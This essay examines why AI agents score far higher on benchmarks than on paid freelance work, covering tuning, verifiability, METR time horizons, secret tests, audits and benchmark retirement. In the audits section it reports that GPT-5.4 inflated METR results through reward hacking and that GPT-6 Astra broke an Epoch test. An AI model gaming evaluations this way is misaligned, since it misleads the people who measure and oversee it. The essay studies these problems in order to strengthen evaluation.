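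The automation rate excludes partial successes, such as a draft that needs an hour of corrections, so it can understate an agent's usefulness to someone willing to check and finish its work. It can also overstate the usefulness of an agent whose failures are hard to spot.

### What a low automation rate says about tuning

Agents score in the nineties on coding benchmarks but have an automation rate of 16% on paid work, so benchmark scores are a poor guide to the share of paid work that an agent can do. This gap is weak evidence that tuning is the reason, because repairing Python code and animating an advertisement are such different jobs. Hong and colleagues list several reasons why scores and real-world ability differ, including training to the benchmark and choosing tasks that are easy to grade. Neither their test nor the others separate these causes, because none compares a tuned model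 with an untuned one.

The change over time is more informative, and it suggests that usefulness has risen along with scores. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 14 points between late 2025 and June 2026, and the top automation rate rose by 13 points over roughly the same period. The increases are similar in size partly by coincidence, since the first figure was approaching its ceiling and the second was still close to zero. But if tuning had produced most of the gains on coding benchmarks, we wouldn't expect such a large improvement on floor plans and ring designs.

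Developers would also have found it harder to tune their agents to the Remote Labor Index. People judge every deliverable, and a developer who wants an official result has to ask Scale AI to evaluate its model, so it can't test hundreds of versions as it could on a public coding benchmark. Labs could still train models on similar projects, and the automation rate should rise if they build more RL environments with design and office software. A client who needs a floor plan would benefit from that tuning if the skill carried over to new projects.

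Fable 5 completed almost twice as many freelance projects as Opus 4.8, yet Hua found no clear difference in how often developers merged the two models' work. Those developers were already merging nearly everything, while freelance clients would have rejected more than 90% of Opus 4.8's projects. People whose agent already handled their work may therefore barely notice a real gain in capability that is obvious to people whose agent kept failing.

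## What besides tuning could explain the gap?

Agents could do much better on benchmarks than at work even if no developer had tuned an agent toward a benchmark. Researchers have offered three explanations: training works best on tasks that software can grade, benchmarks omit much of what makes real work hard, and organizations are slow to adopt new tools. Others think the gap matters less than critics claim, because agents have been improving at almost everything.

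### Training where answers can be checked

Reinforcement learning needs a grader, and one is much easier to build for code or mathematics than for choosing a research direction, where success may take years to show. So a company that only wants the most capable model will make its fastest progress on work that is easy to check. Benchmark designers also need graders and tend to pick the same kinds of task. Scores would then rise faster than usefulness even if developers never looked at a benchmark.

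Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Part of their evidence comes from CRUX, a project that gives agents long, messy tasks. When frontier agents wrote papers based on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected them.

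METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This is better evidence that the chasm exists than that it is growing. The rejected papers are from CRUX's first round of results, so they can't show a trend. METR also reports that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, though an agent could get much better at designing evaluations and still not produce one that an expert would use.

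If verifiability explains the gap, agents should do about as well on private coding tasks as on public ones that are equally hard and equally easy to check. A large drop on the private tasks would point to tuning or contamination instead. The evidence so far is mixed. Agents lost only about three points when CORE-Bench moved to new fields, but the leading model on SWE-Bench Pro scored ten points lower on private code than on public code, though the private code may just be harder.

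This explanation is hard to separate from tuning in practice. One of the main researchers behind the time horizon study wrote for METR (2026) that anything software can grade can also serve as an RL environment. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, a benchmark designer would have to build tasks that are more realistic than the ones labs train on.

### What the tasks leave out

Epoch AI has argued that benchmarks haven't reflected economic impact because their designers had other aims. They wanted to compare models cheaply, so they chose short, gradable tasks just beyond what models could do. Hong and colleagues also say that benchmarks often measure progress against earlier models instead of against human performance. METR's designers, too, mostly pick tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. A benchmark built this way will probably show rapid progress,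 because its tasks are the ones that models are about to learn.

The most obvious thing benchmark tasks leave out is context. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. In METR's original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. The tasks also don't involve several rounds of discussion with a person, although most projects that take months require collaboration.

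Many kinds of work are missing from agent benchmarks altogether. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* reports that the benchmarks studied cover 56.5% of work activities between them. Generalizing from software to the missing work is risky, because agents' abilities vary so much from one kind of work to another. METR found that agents could handle tasks 40 to 100 times longer in software than in visual computer use, partly because models were poor at perceiving what was on the screen.

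Evaluators can test whether missing context explains the gap by giving it to the agents. If the agents then did acceptable work, the missing context would account for the gap. Epoch AI's agents had the background material a new employee would have and still fell short, so missing context can't be the whole explanation, although the agents may have had trouble finding the relevant parts.

### Slow adoption

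In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They expect adoption to trail innovation by decades where mistakes are dangerous. Their newer essay with Bommasani gives the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan made the related argument that no lab milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

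Slow adoption could explain why economic effects lag behind what agents can do. But it can't explain poor results when judges examine the work itself, as they do for freelance projects, because the quality of a floor plan, for example, doesn't depend on how quickly architects adopt AI.

Even the lag in economic effects may have a cause other than slow adoption. Hong and colleagues suggest that the impact lags because work that meets 65% of a standard still needs a person to find and fix each mistake. Epoch AI wasn't reluctant to adopt AI, since it began automating one step of its chart-making once a model could usually do it. If other eager adopters also gained much less than expected from benchmark scores, slow adoption couldn't be the main obstacle. But Epoch AI is a small AI research organization, and it can change its habits far more easily than a hospital can.

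### Scores that rise together

If developers had fitted their agents to a few famous tests, we would expect scores on those tests to rise and other scores to lag. Instead, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this pattern. Epoch AI assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is roughly

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

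where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from many models' scores, so it can compare two models even if they took different tests.

In this model, a developer that tuned to a single benchmark would score higher on it than its other scores predict, so the index is useful for finding isolated tuning. For example, one could check whether models released after a benchmark became popular do better on it than their other results predict.

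The index can't detect tuning to many benchmarks at once. Suppose $C_m=g_m+t_m$, where $g_m$ is ability that carries over to all work and $t_m$ comes from practice that helps only on benchmark-like tasks. If the practice helps on every benchmark, each score depends only on the sum, and no amount of benchmark data can separate the two parts. If a company bought training environments for coding, browsing and office software, its model's scores would look the same as those of a model that had become better at everything.

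Separating them requires testing agents on work where the practice doesn't help. Freelance projects are a reasonable approximation of such work, and the top automation rate on them rose from 2.5% to about 16%, which suggests that $g_m$ has increased. If the index had risen as much while results on such work stayed flat, that would have been strong evidence against general gains.

### From one hour to 27

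METR's time horizon is the other main evidence for general progress. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, usually by paying people to do it, then runs each agent on the task six times. It fits a curve for the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 27 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the agent has a 50% chance of success on a 27-hour task and an 80% chance on a task of just under seven hours. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, and the agent usually finishes much faster.

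A 50% chance of success can also hide large differences between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also found progress on tasks that are hard to score.

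The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Long tasks are a particular concern because, when METR updated its tasks in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take at least eight hours (METR, 2026).

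Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the earlier doublings in time horizon may therefore have required little improvement, but this doesn't apply to more recent ones, because difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length beyond 30 minutes.

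The LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot* raises tuning as a separate objection. It points out that during 2025 the best models' time horizons were between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Descriptions of the tasks are public, and many involve cybersecurity or machine learning, which labs were already trying to improve. The post argues that labs have their own reasons to train on this work, so the chart measures what they are focusing on and may not generalize. It doesn't accuse them of targeting the chart.

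One reply to the post cites the preceding six-year trend and exponential trends in other datasets. The long trend is good evidence against the claim that tuning produced all the growth, because it began years before labs bought RL environments at scale. It is weaker evidence against tuning as a cause of the recent acceleration. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from one hour in March 2025, it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. The remaining growth, about two doublings, might come from better general methods, training on checkable work, or tuning.

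Testing agents on new tasks doesn't settle whether their gains are general, because those tasks can share a format with the agents' training environments. If time horizons kept doubling on such tasks while people judging open-ended work saw no improvement, the case for general gains would fail. The progress METR found on hard-to-score tasks is evidence against that scenario, though the useless evaluations show that models still need to improve a lot.

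### Does real use keep pace?

The blog post *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) suggests that models pay a "messiness tax" when they move from benchmarks to real work. It may be a constant fraction. If an agent handles tasks of length $h$ on a benchmark but only $ch$ in use, and $c$ doesn't change, both lengths double at the same rate. If the doubling time is $T$, real use trails the benchmark by

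$$T\log_2(1/c).$$

With $c=1/10$ and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay is 12 months, so buyers would have to wait a year for the usefulness that today's score suggests.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is much larger and still growing. Naam compared data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons projected from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the projected horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon for the same model. For the best model of September 2026, Naam projected a horizon of 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

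The larger ratio is probably inflated. The longest horizon METR measured for public models was about 27 hours at 50% success, and the horizon at 80% must be shorter. The gap also looks smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, which suggests an internal horizon of two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure. Failures on 12-minute tasks probably come from unclear requests, missing context or tasks that nobody could complete, not from the length of the work.

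Naam's evidence that the gap is growing covers only June to October and depends on projected horizons. If measured horizons confirmed the growth, the gap could not be a constant tax. Tuning could then be responsible, but so could training that improves checkable work fastest. A company could start to separate these explanations by sorting its internal tasks by whether software could grade them. If agents kept pace with the benchmarks on the gradable tasks but lagged on the rest, verifiability would be the better explanation. If they lagged on both, tuning or missing context would be more likely.

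## What keeps a score informative once developers aim at it?

Buyers will keep comparing agents by their scores, so developers will keep aiming at them. Benchmark organizers can't prevent this, but they can make scores harder to inflate and inflation easier to notice. Good evidence shows that private test data and audits catch real problems. Audit trails, independent testing before release and fixed retirement rules are still mostly proposals.

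### Secret tasks

An organizer can guard against contamination by keeping the tasks private, so that developers can't train on them. Grading only a few submissions limits adaptive overfitting, because developers learn little from the scores. Kaggle has long picked its winners this way, and researchers have used its private data to check how far the public scores differed from the private ones.

One of Epoch AI's tests consists of puzzles from a game that it hasn't named. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at these puzzles, although developers probably didn't train them on that game. This is decent evidence of general gains, because developers can't easily practice for a test whose subject they don't know.

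A secret test becomes less secret as it is used, though. An outside tester doesn't have a closed model's weights, so it has to send each task to the developer's servers. The developer then has the text of the test, and an engineer or a stronger model could often work out the answers. A contract can forbid the developer to keep or train on this material, but the tester can't easily check whether it complies.

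When a developer owns a secret test, only that developer can see the tasks, and it has the most to gain from a high score. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, led its Composer 2.5 announcement in May 2026 with scores on its own CursorBench, and Ganhotra points out that nobody outside the company can check them. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay by the person who wrote OpenAI's post on the faults in SWE-bench Verified, suggests that companies give such tests to independent organizations, which would keep the tasks secret and publish results for many companies' models. Readers could then compare the models, but the company that wrote the test would still know best how to prepare for it.

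Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found that private ones saturate about as much as public ones. They advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 were private, and saturation isn't the same as inflation. Even when secrecy prevents inflation, scores can reach the ceiling because the models got better.

### Fresh tasks

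Organizers can also replace the tasks regularly, as SWE-rebench does, so that memorized answers soon become useless. This doesn't protect against tuning to the type of task, and it takes a lot of work. Human review of Terminal-Bench 2.0 averaged three hours per task, according to *Every Benchmark is Broken*, or about 267 hours for 89 tasks. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for creating meaningful new benchmarks.

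Difficulty also changes from one version of a test to the next. Epoch AI tests agents on the strategy game Slay the Spire, which is nearly ten years old, and models have learned a lot about it. To see how much that knowledge helped, its researchers also used the sequel, which came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games on the original's hardest setting and 35% on the sequel's. However, the sequel's hardest setting is easier, and the best human players win an estimated 85% of games in the original and 95% in the sequel. The agent's higher win rate therefore doesn't show that it plays better with less knowledge of the game.

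The human results allow a rough correction for the sequel being easier. Humans won 85% of the time on the original and 95% on the sequel, which raises the odds of winning from 5.7:1 to 19:1, a factor of about 3.4. If the sequel were easier for GPT-6 Astra by the same factor, its win rate should have risen from 17% to about 41%. It rose only to 35%, so prior knowledge may have helped a little in the original, though what is easier for an expert isn't always easier for an agent.

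A more reliable approach is to run the same models on both versions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that METR re-evaluated models after expanding its task suite and changing its testing software. If an organizer can't rerun the models, it can at least label scores from different versions as not comparable. Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars, does this whenever it changes its tests.

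Rabanser and colleagues recommend generating variations automatically, for instance by renaming database fields, reordering a tool's responses or making tools fail at random. This takes much less effort than writing new tasks and makes it harder for an agent to look up the answers online. But an agent tuned to the underlying template would still have an advantage.

### Audits and audit trails

OpenAI and Scale AI have shown how many faulty tasks and graders auditors can find. Broader reviews of benchmark quality go back at least to *BetterBench* (2024), which scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria drawn from expert interviews and earlier research.

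Epoch AI launched its Benchmark Reviews in early October 2026 to provide a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Epoch labels each benchmark "Verified", "Flawed" or "Not enough info". In the batch it announced on October 23, one benchmark was Verified, three were Flawed, and four lacked enough information for a verdict. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common faults are, but it is notable that reviewers couldn't judge half of them. A buyer also can't tell from a Verified label whether a particular agent was tuned to the benchmark, because the label applies only to the test. Epoch also builds its own benchmarks, which gives it a stake in how people see competing ones. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every audit report state the auditors' conflicts of interest.

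Language models can make audits much cheaper. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that cross-checks a benchmark's instructions, solutions and graders against one another. It audited 50 complex bioinformatics tasks for under $15. The paper presents the system as a complement to human review, which seems right, since OpenAI's engineers found more broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro than OpenAI's agent-assisted review did.

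Benchmarks need repeated audits because better agents expose new faults. Nadgir and colleagues say that many errors and shortcuts in CORE-Bench would have been hard to find earlier, when agents rarely got far enough to run into them. GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break one of Epoch's own tests, which is based on a board game. Auditors therefore need to read the run transcripts as well as the tasks. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the raw results implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then threw out the successes that came from reward hacking, which cut the estimate to about 6 hours.

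Ganhotra wants such findings to accompany the score. His article, which *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine, has accepted for publication, proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would report:

- how people reviewed the tasks, and which ones they removed
- which unstated details the tests require
- what the organizers did to limit leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
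- a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks

OpenAI published the conclusions of its audits of the two SWE-bench successors but not its label for each task. Outsiders therefore can't remove the tasks that OpenAI judged broken and recalculate an agent's score. Doing so would show whether an agent that scored above the supposed ceiling did so by passing faulty tasks.

The proposal carries a risk that Ganhotra's norm would have to address. If an organizer publishes the function names and error messages that hidden tests require, the next generation of models may learn them in training. The organizer could avoid this by adding those details to the task descriptions before publishing the trail. No one has yet tested whether audit trails change what buyers choose or what developers report.

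### How the developer got the score

Disclosing the test setup addresses a simpler problem, that two scores on the same benchmark often come from different setups. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone could move a SWE-bench Verified score by up to 11 percentage points. Even on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that needs no tools, one model scored between 74% and 80% depending on the settings.

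Developers change these settings between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and gave it a planning tool. Anthropic ran Claude 4 on all 500 tasks, without the planning tool and with reasoning turned off, then turned reasoning on for Opus 4.6. It averaged results over 5 runs, then 25, then 5 again. OpenAI used 477 tasks and four runs.

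Some of these changes affect scores more than others. Averaging more runs makes a score more precise without raising or lowering it. Leaving out tasks can raise it, but only by a limited amount. A score of 80% on 477 tasks means the model solved about 382, so even if it would have failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full 500 would be 76%. Reasoning, tools and the token budget can have larger effects. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the limit in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising.

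In its playbook, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to state what claim a test supports, then report the model, reasoning setting, tools, scaffold, number of attempts, time, cost, and checks for cheating and contamination. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. These requests are sensible, but OpenAI also asks evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, its own product. That result would be useful to a Codex customer, but a buyer comparing companies also needs results from a common scaffold.

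OpenAI's list omits important information for detecting tuning. It includes the number of attempts only in the final test. To estimate adaptive overfitting, readers would also need to know how many versions the developer tried on the benchmark beforehand, and whether engineers read the failed tasks. A company could disclose everything on the list without revealing that it had chosen the best of 200 checkpoints.

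Independent testing would help with some of this. The essay proposes that companies submit each model to independent nonprofits at least a week before release, and that the nonprofits commit to publishing the results. Several funders would share the cost, and AI companies would hold no seats on the nonprofits' boards. The essay concedes that it would be hard to verify that the submitted model is the one customers get. Meta's entry in Chatbot Arena, for example, differed from the model it released. Companies also have little incentive to join, although large customers could require independent tests before signing a contract. Carmakers attacked Euro NCAP's tests as too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later.

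### More than one number

Publishing accuracy together with cost, consistency and honesty makes it harder to hide a weakness behind a good average, but developers still have an incentive to aim at the numbers. Rabanser and colleagues concede that reliability metrics "can be gamed", which could create a false sense of security.

Developers can raise the consistency score by making an agent solve fewer tasks. Suppose an agent always solves 60 of 100 tasks and has a 50% chance on each of the other 40. Its accuracy is 80% and, given enough runs, its consistency is 0.60. If the developer trains it to give up on the 40 uncertain tasks, its consistency rises to a perfect 1.00 while its accuracy falls to 60%. Anyone who saw both numbers would notice the trade-off, but a buyer looking only at a reliability ranking might choose the agent that solves fewer tasks.

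Extra measures help most when a trick that improves one makes another worse, and less when a single trick, such as copying the answers, improves them all.

### The cost of asking experts

Expert judges can assess what automated graders miss, such as whether a floor plan would satisfy a client. Reviews by METR's maintainers and the Remote Labor Index's judges changed the results a great deal, so expert judging is among the best-supported safeguards. It is also slow. Nadgir and colleagues, who studied whether an agent helps people reproduce research, needed 50 sessions of up to three hours to test a single model, GPT-5.4. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by the time they analyzed the results.

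Small samples also make expert results noisy. Epoch AI gave each model one attempt at each of its 11 tasks, and Mantell and Stewart report that no model could reliably meet Epoch's standards. But an agent that failed all 11 could still have a true success rate of up to about 24%, assuming the tasks were a random sample of Epoch's work. Developers can also target human judgment, as they did on Chatbot Arena. Organizers can reduce the cost of expert review by having experts judge a random sample of the work that passes the automated tests, which would also show whether the tests were becoming less trustworthy.

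### When to retire a benchmark

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing a benchmark's best score $s_1$ with the fifth-best $s_5$:

$$S=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right]$$

Here SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is near 1 when that difference is small relative to SE and falls toward 0 as it grows. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7.

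That count depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they replaced the number of tasks with its square root, so a 500-task benchmark is treated as if it had about 22. If its best model scores 85% and its fifth-best 80%, the saturation index is 0.82, which counts as high. With all 500 tasks in the formula, it would be 0.01, which counts as low. When the researchers used the full task counts, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order changed little. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated. Its finding that larger tests hold up better is also partly built into the formula, though larger tests do distinguish more reliably between models with similar scores.

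The researchers advise designers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark. This would make it harder for a company to abandon a test just because a rival had taken the lead. So far this is only a recommendation. OpenAI's two withdrawals both followed audits done after the scores had begun to look suspicious.

Nadgir and colleagues object to retiring a benchmark just because accuracy no longer distinguishes the top models. On CORE-Bench v1.1, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high effort both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost roughly 60% less. The benchmark can also show what a scaffold contributes. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 solved every task with at least one of the three scaffolds tested, so a developer could learn more from the failures than from the average score.

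This argument holds for a benchmark with sound tasks whose answers the agents don't know, and such a benchmark can remain useful for years after it saturates. If agents have memorized the answers, comparing their costs shows only how cheaply they can recall them, so a badly contaminated benchmark needs new tasks. Faulty graders are less of a problem, because organizers can repair or remove the affected tasks and rescore old transcripts.
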